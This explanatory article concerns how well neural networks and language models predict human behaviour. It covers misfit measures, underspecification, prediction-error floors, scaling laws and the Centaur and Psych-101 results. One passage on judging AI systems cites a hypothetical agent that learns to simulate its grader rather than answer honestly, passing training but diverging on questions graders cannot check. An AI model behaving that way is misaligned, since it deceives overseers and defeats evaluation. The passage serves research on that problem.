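# Fitting human behaviour with more data and training, and what the fit says about generalisation

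## Fit, generalisation and overparameterised models

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers so that the function's outputs come close to recorded examples. When the examples are behavioural data, meaning records of what people did in given situations (their choices, ratings, reading times or written text), the trained network predicts human behaviour. Psychologists build small networks of this kind to study how people learn and decide. A language model is a very large one, trained to predict the next word or piece of a word in text that people wrote.

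More data and more training usually bring a network's predictions closer to what people did. But we need a further premise to conclude that a network that predicts people closely will also match them in situations nobody recorded, and most of the dispute is about whether anyone has a good one.

### A person with two buttons

In a task psychologists call a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine, a person repeatedly chooses between two buttons. One button gives a small reward more often than the other, but the person isn't told which, and the better button changes from time to time. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, used a version in which people pressed left or right for chocolates and crackers. In each 40-second block, the better button gave a reward with probability 0.25, 0.125 or 0.08, and the other with probability 0.05. After a rewarded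 press, the button turned green and a picture of the snack appeared.

On each trial, the network in that work takes as input which button the person pressed last and whether that press was rewarded. It is a recurrent network, so it carries numbers forward from trial to trial and can keep a running summary of earlier presses and rewards. It outputs the probability that the person will press each of the two buttons next. It is trained to predict the person's choices, including bad ones, regardless of how many crackers the network would have won.

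### Training and the measure of misfit

The usual measure of misfit is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the person's actual choice. Lower is better. Suppose the network gives the left button a probability of 0.7. If the person presses left, the misfit is −ln 0.7, or 0.357 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the person presses right, it is −ln 0.3, or 1.204 nats. The measure penalises confident mistakes heavily, giving a misfit of 4.6 nats for a press to which the network gave a probability of 0.01.

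Researchers average this number over many trials and compare it with the average for blind guessing, which is ln 2 (0.693 nats) per trial with two options and ln 4 (1.386 nats) with four, the case that Xie (2026) treats in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*. When people vary their choices under the same conditions, even the best possible predictor with the same inputs has an average above zero, and this remainder is called the irreducible error. A good fit therefore means matching the whole distribution of human responses to each stimulus, which is the target Ma and Peters (2020) set in *A neural network walks into a lab*, rather than predicting every press correctly. If people in some situation press left seven times in ten, the network should give left a probability of 0.7.

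Training lowers the average misfit by gradient descent. It starts from random weights, computes how steeply the misfit changes with each weight, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the misfit. The update is θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the weights, L for the misfit, ∇L for its slope and η for the step size.

A network with a single weight w shows one step of this. Let the probability of left be 1/(1 + e^(−w)), which is 0.7 when w is 0.847. If the person presses left, the slope of the misfit is the probability minus one, or −0.3. With a step size of 0.5, w rises by 0.15 to 0.997, which raises the probability of left to 0.73 and lowers the misfit on that trial from 0.357 to 0.314. Training a real network repeats this step many times, updating all the weights at once and usually using a small batch of trials each time.

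### Held-out data and new kinds of case

A flexible network can fit the training trials more closely by learning chance details, such as one person happening to press right on trial 212. These details don't recur in new data, so researchers hold some data back and score the network on that. Dezfouli and colleagues left out one person at a time, trained the network on the others, and predicted the behaviour of the person left out. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, divided the trials into separate portions for training, for choosing settings such as network size, and for the final score. They kept the last two apart because a score overstates a network's performance if the same trials also helped to select it.

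Held-out data come from the same source as the training data. Cases of the kind that source supplied are in-distribution, and other kinds are out-of-distribution. In the snack task, a new volunteer from the same clinic using the same two buttons is in-distribution. Adding a third button, or letting presses lose snacks as well as win them, makes the task out-of-distribution. Even a seventy-year-old doing the original task is out-of-distribution, because the participants were between 16 and 33 years old.

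*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a good held-out score as a contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution. The contract covers nothing else. Generalisation in the broad sense is how a network behaves on any case outside its training set, but many writers use the word only for cases from the training distribution. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), for instance, defines it as accurate prediction on new data from the same underlying distribution. A reader therefore needs to know which sense a writer means by "deep networks generalise well".

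### Many ways to the same fit

In the recorded sessions, the green button and the picture of the snack always came together. Suppose that a network received both as inputs, each coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, and computed the log-odds of repeating the last press (the logarithm of the probability of repeating divided by the probability of switching) as a × green + b × snack. Suppose also, with figures invented for illustration, that people repeated a winning press 73 per cent of the time and any other press half the time. The sum of a and b would then have to be 1, but the data would not determine either value separately.

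| a | b | Probability of repeating after green with snack | Probability of repeating after green alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 5 | −4 | 0.73 | 0.99 |

All four settings have the same negative log-likelihood on every recorded trial and every held-out trial. Ten million more trials of the same kind would not distinguish them, but a few trials in which the button turned green and no snack followed would begin to.

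D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors with equally good held-out performance. This is a problem when the predictors disagree out of distribution, as in the last column of the table. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) includes this disagreement in its definition, counting only the ways to fit the data that give different out-of-distribution predictions. The condition is needed because many differences between networks don't affect their predictions. For example, swapping two units inside a network, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the predictions.

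The toy network has two weights, whereas modern networks often have far more weights than training examples. An overparameterised network has enough weights to fit its training data perfectly in many different ways, so underspecification is normal. The table shows that underspecification can also arise without surplus weights, wherever two features of the situation always vary together in the data. Not every network that predicts people's behaviour is overparameterised. Dezfouli and colleagues' networks had between 190 and 1,960 weights, and the healthy participants alone supplied about 45,000 presses.

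Training still returns only one of the many settings that fit the data. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one function rather than another when both fit. In the toy network, gradient descent determines the setting. If both weights start at zero, their updates are identical on every trial because their inputs are always identical, and training ends at a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. If the green light is coded as 2 instead of 1, the updates to a are twice as large as those to b, and training ends at a = 0.4 and b = 0.2. The predicted probability of repeating after green alone rises from 0.62 to 0.69, while the fit to the records stays the same. The coding therefore acts as a claim about human psychology, even though nobody who chooses it thinks of it that way.

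No method can generalise without such a bias. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) points out that deductive logic alone forces no relation between seen and unseen data. For example, that the sun has risen every day so far does not entail that it will rise tomorrow. The bias can be a ban or a preference. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates the difference with curves fitted to points. One can allow only straight lines, or allow very wiggly curves but penalise them more the more they wiggle. With the penalty, points that lie on a line are still fitted with a line, and other points can be fitted with something else. Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias and thinks it describes deep networks better than a ban does.

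### Three meanings of greater fit

The claim that one network fits human behaviour better than another can mean three things. The first is a lower misfit on the training data, which a large enough network can achieve by memorising. The second is a lower misfit on held-out data of the same kind, which is what researchers usually report and which rules out mere memorising. The third is closer agreement with what people would do in new kinds of situation, such as those with three buttons, with losses, or with a green light and no snack.

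A model can have one of these kinds of fit without the others. A network that has memorised its training trials fits them very well but may predict the next volunteer worse than chance. The four settings in the table tie on both the recorded and the held-out data, yet at most one of them is right about the green light alone. Only accurate prediction in a new situation would justify using the network as a stand-in for people there, and a held-out score does not measure that. Measuring it requires data from the new situation, which stops being new once researchers train the network on those data.

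### The argument

The worry about fit and generalisation can now go into four steps.

1. More behavioural data and more training improve a network's fit to observed behaviour, both on the recorded data and on held-out data from the same source.
2. An overparameterised network can reach that fit in many different ways.
3. Those ways can differ in what they predict for situations that the data did not cover.
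4. So the fit alone leaves the network's behaviour in those situations uncertain.

Step 1 is an empirical regularity. Steps 2 and 3 are close to plain mathematics, and step 3 is only the claim that the ways can differ; on many new cases they may all agree. Step 4 is compatible with success. Training may well find the setting that matches the person, but the score would have looked the same if it had not. Most of the disagreement is over the word "alone", since someone who also understands the training method's inductive bias, or who has looked inside the network, has evidence beyond the fit.

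The main objection is that deep networks generalise far better in practice than step 2 suggests. Vardi (2022) notes in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that most solutions that fit an overparameterised network's training data generalise badly, but that gradient-based training seems biased towards the ones that generalise well.

### Models of the mind and judgements about AI

Psychologists want a model to explain how people make choices as well as predict them, but a network can predict choices through a different process from the one people use. Xie observes that past button presses partly result from past rewards, so they can support good predictions of the next press even when the network never receives the rewards. Dezfouli and colleagues note that, with their own method, a network trained on many people might infer from the early trials whether someone is a fast or slow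 learner and use that to improve its later predictions. The person making the choices is presumably not doing this. Ma and Peters write that a powerful network's fit to the behaviour it was trained on is "neither surprising nor necessarily insightful".

When the AI system is itself the one observed, developers watch how it behaves in training and tests to work out how it will behave in use. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies the four steps almost directly. It argues that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so generalise differently. The same holds when a system is described in terms of goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that could have learned either to be honest or to simulate the process that grades its answers. The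 two look alike if the grades are correct throughout training, but they differ on questions too hard for the graders.

Papers disagree about how much uncertainty this leaves. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that current evidence does not justify confident claims about a broad property such as safety across many situations. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) says that training shapes behaviour fairly reliably in-distribution, but that researchers have repeatedly been surprised by behaviour out of distribution. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) takes a middle position. It argues that if a system is competent and chooses what it expects to work best, its observed behaviour partly determines what it will do in a new environment. An observer may be able to rule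 out some actions without being able to predict which one the system will take.

A larger test solves only part of the problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three requirements for inferring behaviour in use from behaviour in a test. The sample must be large enough to tell a real difference from noise, the test cases must represent those that will arise in use, and good performance must extend beyond the particular items in the test. Using ten times as many items of the same kind helps meet the first requirement but does little for the other two.

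## How far more data and training can lower prediction error

A large enough network can reduce its error on the training trials to arbitrarily close to zero. On held-out trials, more data and training can lower the error no further than the irreducible error, which depends on what the network receives as input.

### Fitting recorded data perfectly

As Liang (2025) explains in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, the universal approximation theorem of 1989 shows that a neural network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a compact domain if the layer has enough units. A function is continuous if small changes in the input never make the output jump, and a domain is compact if it is closed and bounded, as when every input lies between 0 and 1. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist,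 but not that gradient descent will find them or that a particular dataset contains enough information to pick out the right function.

For a finite list of records, a much smaller network is enough. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n different records of d numbers each. The network first uses d weights to turn each record into a different single number. It then has n units, each with a threshold just below one record's number. A unit outputs zero below its threshold and rises in a straight line above it. The record with the lowest number activates only one unit, so that unit's output weight can be set to give the right answer. The next record activates two units, and the second unit's output weight can correct the remaining error. Repeating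 this for each record in increasing order fits them all exactly. For a thousand records with ten inputs each, this construction uses 2,010 weights.

A model can match every recorded choice only if the recorded situations differ wherever the choices do. If someone pressed left once and right once in identical recorded situations, no function of the situation can match both presses. This limit rarely affects a recurrent network, because long histories of presses and rewards almost never repeat exactly.

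Zhang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training finds such fits. They took CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so that a photograph of a truck might be labelled "frog". They kept the network, the training method and all its settings the same. They repeated this with ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The results below are for networks trained without any of the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation.

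| Photographs and labels | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, true labels | 100.0 | 85.75 |
| CIFAR10, random labels | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53 | 59.80 |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20 | 0.11 |

With random labels there was nothing to learn, and test accuracy was no better than guessing. The CIFAR10 network, with about 1.65 million weights, still fitted all 50,000 labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. Its training accuracy was the same whether the labels were true or random, so a perfect training score is no evidence that a network has found a regularity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also concludes that deep networks are not effectively simple models, because training that could reach only simple functions would have failed on the random labels.

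Human behaviour is more like the data in an intermediate version of the experiment, where Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels. The networks again fitted the training set perfectly, but held-out error rose steadily as the share of random labels grew. The networks had learned the remaining regularity and memorised the rest. Memorising need not ruin held-out performance, as the 85.75 per cent in the table shows. Enlarging a network beyond the size at which it fits the training set perfectly can even lower its held-out error again, a pattern known as double descent.

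### The floor under held-out error

Suppose that people in some situation give response r with probability p(r), and that a network gives it probability q(r). Whenever r occurs the misfit is −ln q(r), and r occurs a fraction p(r) of the time. The expected misfit is therefore −Σ p(r) ln q(r), where the sum runs over all possible responses. Adding and subtracting Σ p(r) ln p(r) splits it in two:

−Σ p(r) ln q(r) = −Σ p(r) ln p(r) + Σ p(r) ln [p(r)/q(r)]

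The first term on the right is the entropy of the behaviour, which measures how variable it is. The network's predictions don't appear in it, so training can't change it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network from the behaviour. It is never negative, because ln x is never more than x − 1, and it is zero only when q equals p for every response. The prediction error therefore can't fall below the entropy. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) uses the same identity to compare economic models by how short a description of the data each allows. The entropy is the shortest possible average length, and the divergence is the extra length that a wrong model adds.

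If a person picks A 70 per cent of the time and B otherwise, with no pattern, no amount of data or training can lower the expected log loss below −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.611 nats per choice. Giving A and B equal probability scores 0.693, so even knowing the person's exact probabilities lowers the loss by only 0.082 nats.

| Probability the network gives A | Expected misfit (nats) | Excess over the floor |
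|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.022 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.639 | 0.028 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.154 |

A network that gives A a probability of 0.9 has the person's favourite right but still scores worse than guessing. Close to the floor, however, small errors in the probability add little to the score. The excess is about (q − p)²/[2p(1 − p)], where p is now the person's probability of choosing A and q is the network's estimate of it, so halving the error cuts the excess to a quarter. An error of five percentage points adds only about 0.006 nats per choice. A network can therefore score very near the floor and still make errors that would matter to someone who needed the probability itself.

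In the simplest case, a researcher estimates the person's probability p from n past choices. The squared error of the estimate averages p(1 − p)/n, so by the same formula the expected excess is about 1/(2n). This is about 0.005 nats after 100 choices and 0.0025 after 200. Recording more choices after that can lower it very little.

The floor depends on the network's inputs, though. Suppose the 70 per cent is an average over a group, half of them young people who pick A 90 per cent of the time and half older people who pick it 50 per cent of the time. The floor for a network that doesn't receive age is 0.611 nats. With age, the floor is the average of the two groups' entropies, 0.325 and 0.693, which is 0.509. A person's past choices can lower the floor further. Someone who picks A seven times, then B three times, and repeats this cycle for ever also picks A 70 per cent of the time, but a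 network with the last ten choices as input could predict every choice. An extra input can never raise the floor, although it may raise the error of a network that has too few examples to learn how to use it.

"Irreducible" error is therefore irreducible only for a given set of inputs. Liang argues that if a model's error is already close to this minimum, looking for a better formula with the same inputs is futile, and better predictions require measuring something new, such as people's demographic details or how the experimenter framed the question.

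### Estimating the floor and measuring completeness

Nobody observes p directly, so researchers have to estimate the lowest achievable error. Ma and Peters warn that the entropy of behaviour is notoriously hard to estimate, especially when an experiment allows many responses or never repeats a stimulus. When the same situations recur often, researchers can use a simple lookup table, as Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) do in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*. Each distinct situation has one row, which holds the best single prediction from the training data. The table's error on held-out responses approximates the lowest error that any model with those inputs could reach.

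They use it to define a theory's completeness:

completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the theory) / (error of the naive rule − lowest achievable error)

A theory that does no better than the naive rule scores 0 per cent, and one that reaches the floor scores 100 per cent. The definition works with any measure of error. Cueva's version measures error as description length in nats, and its floor is the entropy of the behaviour given the inputs.

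Fudenberg and colleagues' first test used 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich. The students all considered the same 50 two-outcome lotteries and, for each one, named the certain sum they thought was as good as the lottery. The error was the average squared difference between prediction and answer, so the best prediction for each lottery is the average answer. The naive rule predicted the lottery's expected value.

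| Model | Squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value (naive rule) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Expected utility theory allows the value of money to rise more or less steeply with the amount. Cumulative prospect theory also allows for people treating gains and losses differently and misjudging probabilities. It has only four adjustable numbers, yet on these lotteries a neural network of any size could barely improve on it. Its error was 67.38, and the lowest possible error is about 65.58. This comparison is approximate because the standard errors are 4.49 and 3.00, respectively.

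In another of their tests, the raw error is misleading in the opposite direction. People typed strings meant to look like eight flips of a fair coin, and the task was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. Always answering "50 per cent" gives a squared error of 0.25, and the better of two psychological models reached 0.2492, which makes the process look unpredictable. The lookup table, which had 128 rows filled from 21,975 strings, reached 0.2441, so the psychological model was only 14 per cent complete. A coarser table that used only the number of heads so far reached 0.2464, so the order of the flips also helped to predict the eighth.

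Completeness also depends on which situations the experimenter chose. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a model of how people play an unfamiliar game, in which some players choose at random and others reason one or more steps ahead. The model was 68 per cent complete on one set of 359 games and 97 per cent complete on 175 games in which one move was by far the best reply to random play. They likewise caution that prospect theory's 95 per cent completeness comes from lotteries with only two outcomes.

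They also lowered the floor for risky choice by adding an input. They sorted people into three groups by their answers on five lotteries, built a separate table for each group, and got an error of 55.45 on the remaining lotteries. This is only loosely comparable with 65.58 because the held-out answers were different, but it suggests that a good part of the "noise" came from lasting differences between people.

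Lookup tables fail when situations rarely repeat, as in most data from outside the laboratory. Ma and Peters propose using a large trained network to estimate the floor instead. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) does so and reports that scale does not limit prediction on the kinds of experiment its models were trained on. However, a network's held-out error is the entropy plus the network's divergence, so on average it lies above the true floor. Using this error as the floor makes other theories look more complete than they are.

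A model can reach the lowest achievable prediction error and still tell us little about new situations. A lookup table for risky choice with fifty rows, one for each lottery, makes no prediction for a fifty-first. Prospect theory fits the fifty lotteries slightly less well but makes a prediction for every lottery.

### How quickly more data approach the floor

Text is the largest record of human behaviour, and for text researchers have measured how held-out error falls with scale. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the study that introduced the language model Chinchilla, fitted a curve to more than 400 training runs:

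L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the held-out negative log-likelihood per token, where a token is a word or piece of a word. N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and text. A/N^α is the error added by the network's finite size, and B/D^β is the error added by the finite amount of training text. A and B set the sizes of these two terms, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

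In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the runs from a published chart by converting each dot's position and colour into numbers. They then excluded five outliers and refitted the same formula.

| Constant | 2022 estimate | 2024 re-estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
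| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The original fit was worse because its optimiser stopped too early, as one of the lead researchers later confirmed. The researchers had averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, which made the result so small that the software treated the search as finished.

Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the 2024 constants, its predicted error is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.974 nats per token. Doubling the text multiplies the last term by 2^(−0.3658), or 0.776, which lowers it from 0.075 to 0.058. The total error falls by 0.017 nats, or less than one per cent. The geometric mean of the probabilities the network assigns to the actual next token rises from 13.9 to 14.1 per cent. A second doubling would lower the error by another 0.013 nats, and infinitely many doublings would lower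 it by 0.075 nats in total.

Doubling the data halved the excess for the person with two options, but here it removes less than a quarter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that with exponents this small, multiplying computation by a large factor reduces error only modestly. It also treats the formula as a local description of particular experiments, since the slope can vary with the conditions.

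Later work mostly keeps the shape of the curve and revises the details. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fitted the eight public Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion weights, with the exponent for training time fixed at one third. With that exponent, doubling the training time removes 21 per cent of the training-time term, close to the 22 per cent that the 2024 constants give for doubling the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted six Pythia models with and without a floor, and found that leaving the floor out changed the exponent for network size by a factor of nearly two.

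The floor is hard to estimate. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) follows the 2022 study in interpreting E as the entropy of natural text. But E is the level at which a fitted curve flattens out, far beyond the actual runs, and the curve for another kind of network might flatten out lower. E is also specific to a body of text, and *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026) describes it as the loss inherent to the dataset. E differs by 0.124 nats between the two columns of the table above, about seven times as much as doubling Chinchilla's text would lower the loss. In particle physics, the floor for the task in *Predict before you train* (2026) must be above zero, but a fit to 136 points showed only that it was below about 0.2.

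### Repeated passes and the supply of human data

In the formula, text that the network has already seen counts the same as new text. But if the person with two options has made ten recorded choices, seven of them A, the estimated probability of A is 0.7 with a standard error of about 0.14, and going over the same ten choices a hundred times doesn't make that estimate any more certain. Repeated passes help a network until it has learned the regularities in its data, after which they mostly let it memorise the data.

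When Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageNet with true labels and no technique to discourage memorising, test accuracy peaked at 63.16 per cent and then fell to 59.80 per cent by the end of training, while training accuracy reached 99.53 per cent. On CIFAR10 they saw no benefit from stopping early. More training on the same data can therefore improve held-out fit, leave it unchanged or worsen it, even as the fit to the training data keeps improving.

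New data avoid the problem but may not exist in the amounts required. With the 2024 constants, halving Chinchilla's data term takes 6.7 times as much text, or about 9 trillion tokens. Cutting it to a tenth takes about 540 times as much, or about 760 trillion tokens. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) calls the supply of sufficiently high-quality tokens an emerging bottleneck, and cites this as a reason to look for better training methods and network designs. Either could lower prediction error without more text. Text from language models is easy to produce, but a network trained on it fits the behaviour of those models, which helps it predict people only to the extent that the models already resemble them.

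Laboratory data are far scarcer. The largest of Fudenberg and colleagues' three datasets has 23,137 choices in games. That was enough to estimate a floor on prediction error because the choices came from only 486 games, so each game had many players. Spreading the same number of choices over 23,137 different games would cover more situations, but a lookup table could show almost nothing about how much people vary within each game.

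### Extending the curve

Forecasts of how far prediction error will fall extend a fitted curve well past the largest training run. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a new one on a public collection of training runs. The Chinchilla formula accounted for 99.5 per cent of the variation in the runs used to fit it, but its error rose from 0.77 when interpolating between those runs to 2.46 at the farthest extrapolation. The new formula had about half the error when interpolating (0.41), but its error at the farthest extrapolation was only slightly lower (2.32).

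Even with the right formula, constants that fit the observed runs similarly well can give very different forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, kept the Chinchilla formula and searched for other values of its five constants that matched the runs at least as well as the standard fitting procedure did. On four real collections of runs, the resulting estimates of the computation needed to reach a given error differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread comes from poor optimisation, since the standard procedure missed the best possible fit by 2 to 180 per cent. But in an artificial example, two curves that were both provably within one per cent of the best fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

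## What scaling has bought in predicting human behaviour

Prospect theory left almost nothing for a better model to predict on Fudenberg and colleagues' fifty lotteries. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) then trained a deep network on people's choices in a wider range of risky problems, about 13,000 in all. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* recounts that the network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories missed. Its estimate of how people value money had the S shape that prospect theory proposes, flattening out towards large gains and large losses, but people's valuations depended on context in ways that no theory had formalised.

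Since then, researchers have expanded the data from one kind of choice to hundreds of experiments and have switched from purpose-built networks to language models. Prediction has improved most for new people doing tasks the models were trained on. The gains are less consistent on new tasks, and more training has made prediction worse for some kinds of behaviour.

### Centaur and Psych-101

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) rewrote 160 psychological experiments by hand in a common text format. Each document contains the instructions and everything that one participant saw, chose and learned in a session. The collection, called Psych-101, has 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. It covers slot-machine tasks, gambles, memory tests, category learning and planning problems.

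They then fine-tuned a language model on these documents, which means that they trained an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The model was Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had trained on ordinary text and which has 70 billion weights. They kept those weights fixed and added small trainable parts called low-rank adapters. A layer of the original model multiplies its inputs X by a table of weights W. With an adapter, the layer computes

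Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

where L₁ and L₂ are two thin tables and α sets how much they count. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million weights. An adapter of rank 8 has one table of 1,000 by 8 and another of 8 by 1,000, or 16,000 weights in all. In the resulting model, Centaur, the adapters add 0.15 per cent to the number of weights. The misfit that training lowered counted only the participants' responses and ignored the instructions. A single pass through the data took about five days on one processor, and longer training led to overfitting.

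Binz and colleagues kept a tenth of the participants out of training. They scored Centaur on these participants and then on experiments that differed from any in Psych-101. The scores below are negative log-likelihoods in nats per response.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
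| Slot machines with three arms | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The cognitive models are formulas that psychologists devised for particular tasks, such as prospect theory for gambles. Centaur predicted the behaviour of new participants better than these models in all but one experiment. Its misfit of 0.44 means that it typically assigned a probability of 64 per cent to the response the person gave, compared with 57 per cent for the cognitive models and 56 per cent for Llama before fine-tuning.

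Some of Centaur's lead probably comes from the information it could use. Each cognitive model had one set of fitted numbers for all participants, so a prospect theory model made the same predictions for a cautious person and a reckless one. Centaur received each person's earlier choices in the session and could adjust its predictions to them. On Peterson and colleagues' risky-choice problems, which are part of Psych-101, the cognitive model scored 0.66, hardly better than guessing at 0.69, while Centaur scored 0.43. A version of prospect theory fitted to each person would have been a stronger baseline.

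The altered tasks are a stronger test than the new participants. In the two-step task, a person makes one choice that leads to a second, and the pattern of choices indicates whether the person plans ahead or only repeats choices that were rewarded. In the Psych-101 version, spaceships fly to planets to find treasure. The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, and Centaur kept its advantage.

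The three-armed task changed both the task's structure and its cover story. The cognitive model predicted choices poorly, scoring 0.98 nats against 1.10 for guessing, but its parameters were fitted to a single two-armed experiment. Centaur had trained on tasks with two arms and on others with more than three, so a three-armed task fell between cases in its training data. Logical reasoning was further from that data, since Psych-101 has problems about probability and causes but none about logic. Fine-tuning improved predictions there too, although Binz and colleagues had no cognitive model to compare with. Centaur also predicted people's behaviour well in six more sets of experiments, including moral decisions and economic games. Smaller models and models without the fine-tuning did so less consistently.

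Predicting the next choice is easier than producing a whole session, because each prediction can use the person's real choices up to that point. Binz and colleagues therefore also let Centaur make every choice itself. In a two-armed task that measures how people explore, it earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. In the two-step task, some of its simulated sessions looked like planning, some like repeating rewarded choices, and some like a mixture. People's sessions vary in the same way, and a model of the average person would not have reproduced that variation.

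### Model size and the number of participants

Centaur's results leave open whether it needed 70 billion weights or ten million choices. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), Oh and Gobet varied these separately. They fine-tuned fourteen language models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion weights, on Psych-101. They also varied the adapter rank from 4 to 64 and the amount of training data from one sixteenth of the dataset to all of it. To compare model sizes, they relied mainly on eight models from the Qwen3 and Llama families, all of which could take in long sessions. Some of the other models could take in so little text that they lost a quarter or more of the trials.

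On held-out participants, fine-tuning made far more difference than size. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion weights, improved from 0.731 nats to 0.528. The 14-billion-weight model improved from 0.647 to 0.509, so after fine-tuning it was only 0.019 nats better than the smallest. All eight models ended up between 0.509 and 0.537, and Centaur's score on the same test was also in that range.

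Additional participants helped less and less. Four successive doublings of the data, from a sixteenth to the full set, lowered the misfit of the largest Qwen model by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 nats, a total of 0.046. Fine-tuning on all the data lowered the misfit by 0.138 nats, so the first sixteenth accounted for about two thirds of the improvement.

Oh and Gobet then tested the same models on eighteen experiments that were not in Psych-101, taken from its larger successor, Psych-201. The eight models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033 nats, a spread of 0.244. The two spreads aren't strictly comparable, because some of the new experiments have many possible responses, which makes every model's misfit larger. But a measure that adjusts for the number of responses gives a similar contrast. It is the share of the misfit from guessing that a model removes, so guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction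 scores 1. The eight models scored between 0.45 and 0.48 on Psych-101, and between 0.26 and 0.45 on the new experiments.

The next table gives the improvement, in nats, from making a model ten times larger.

| Models | Psych-101 | Unseen experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 before fine-tuning | 0.062 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3 after fine-tuning | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Llama before fine-tuning | 0.177 | 0.204 |
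| Llama after fine-tuning | 0.026 | 0.172 |

After fine-tuning, larger models were barely better than smaller ones at predicting choices in the familiar experiments, but they kept most of their advantage in the unseen ones. They already had that advantage before training on any of these choices, so it presumably comes from what they learned from ordinary text, such as how to follow unfamiliar instructions, rather than from learning more from the behavioural data.

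All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best untuned model on Psych-101, but only three, the Qwen models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, did so on the unseen experiments. The comparison is demanding because the best untuned model was one of the largest. Each of the eight main models improved on its own untuned version, on average over the eighteen experiments. The count of three is also partly due to a few experiments in which people typed numbers or moved a slider, where misfits reach 3 or 4 nats and weigh heavily in the average. On the adjusted measure, which leaves those experiments out, five of the fourteen beat the best untuned model.

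The advantage of size was also concentrated in certain kinds of task. This table uses the adjusted measure, so higher is better.

| Unseen experiments | Qwen 0.6B, fine-tuned | Qwen 14B, fine-tuned | Qwen 14B, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions (2) | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Planning over several steps (2) | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Slot machines (4) | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Language, attention and arithmetic (7) | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

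Psych-101 contains many decision-making, slot-machine and planning tasks. On new experiments of those kinds, the small fine-tuned model did at least as well as an untuned model more than twenty times its size. It did much worse than the larger model on the tasks about grammar, word meaning, attention and arithmetic, which have few counterparts in Psych-101. "Unseen" experiments therefore vary in how closely they resemble the training data, and fine-tuning helped small models most on the ones that resembled it most.

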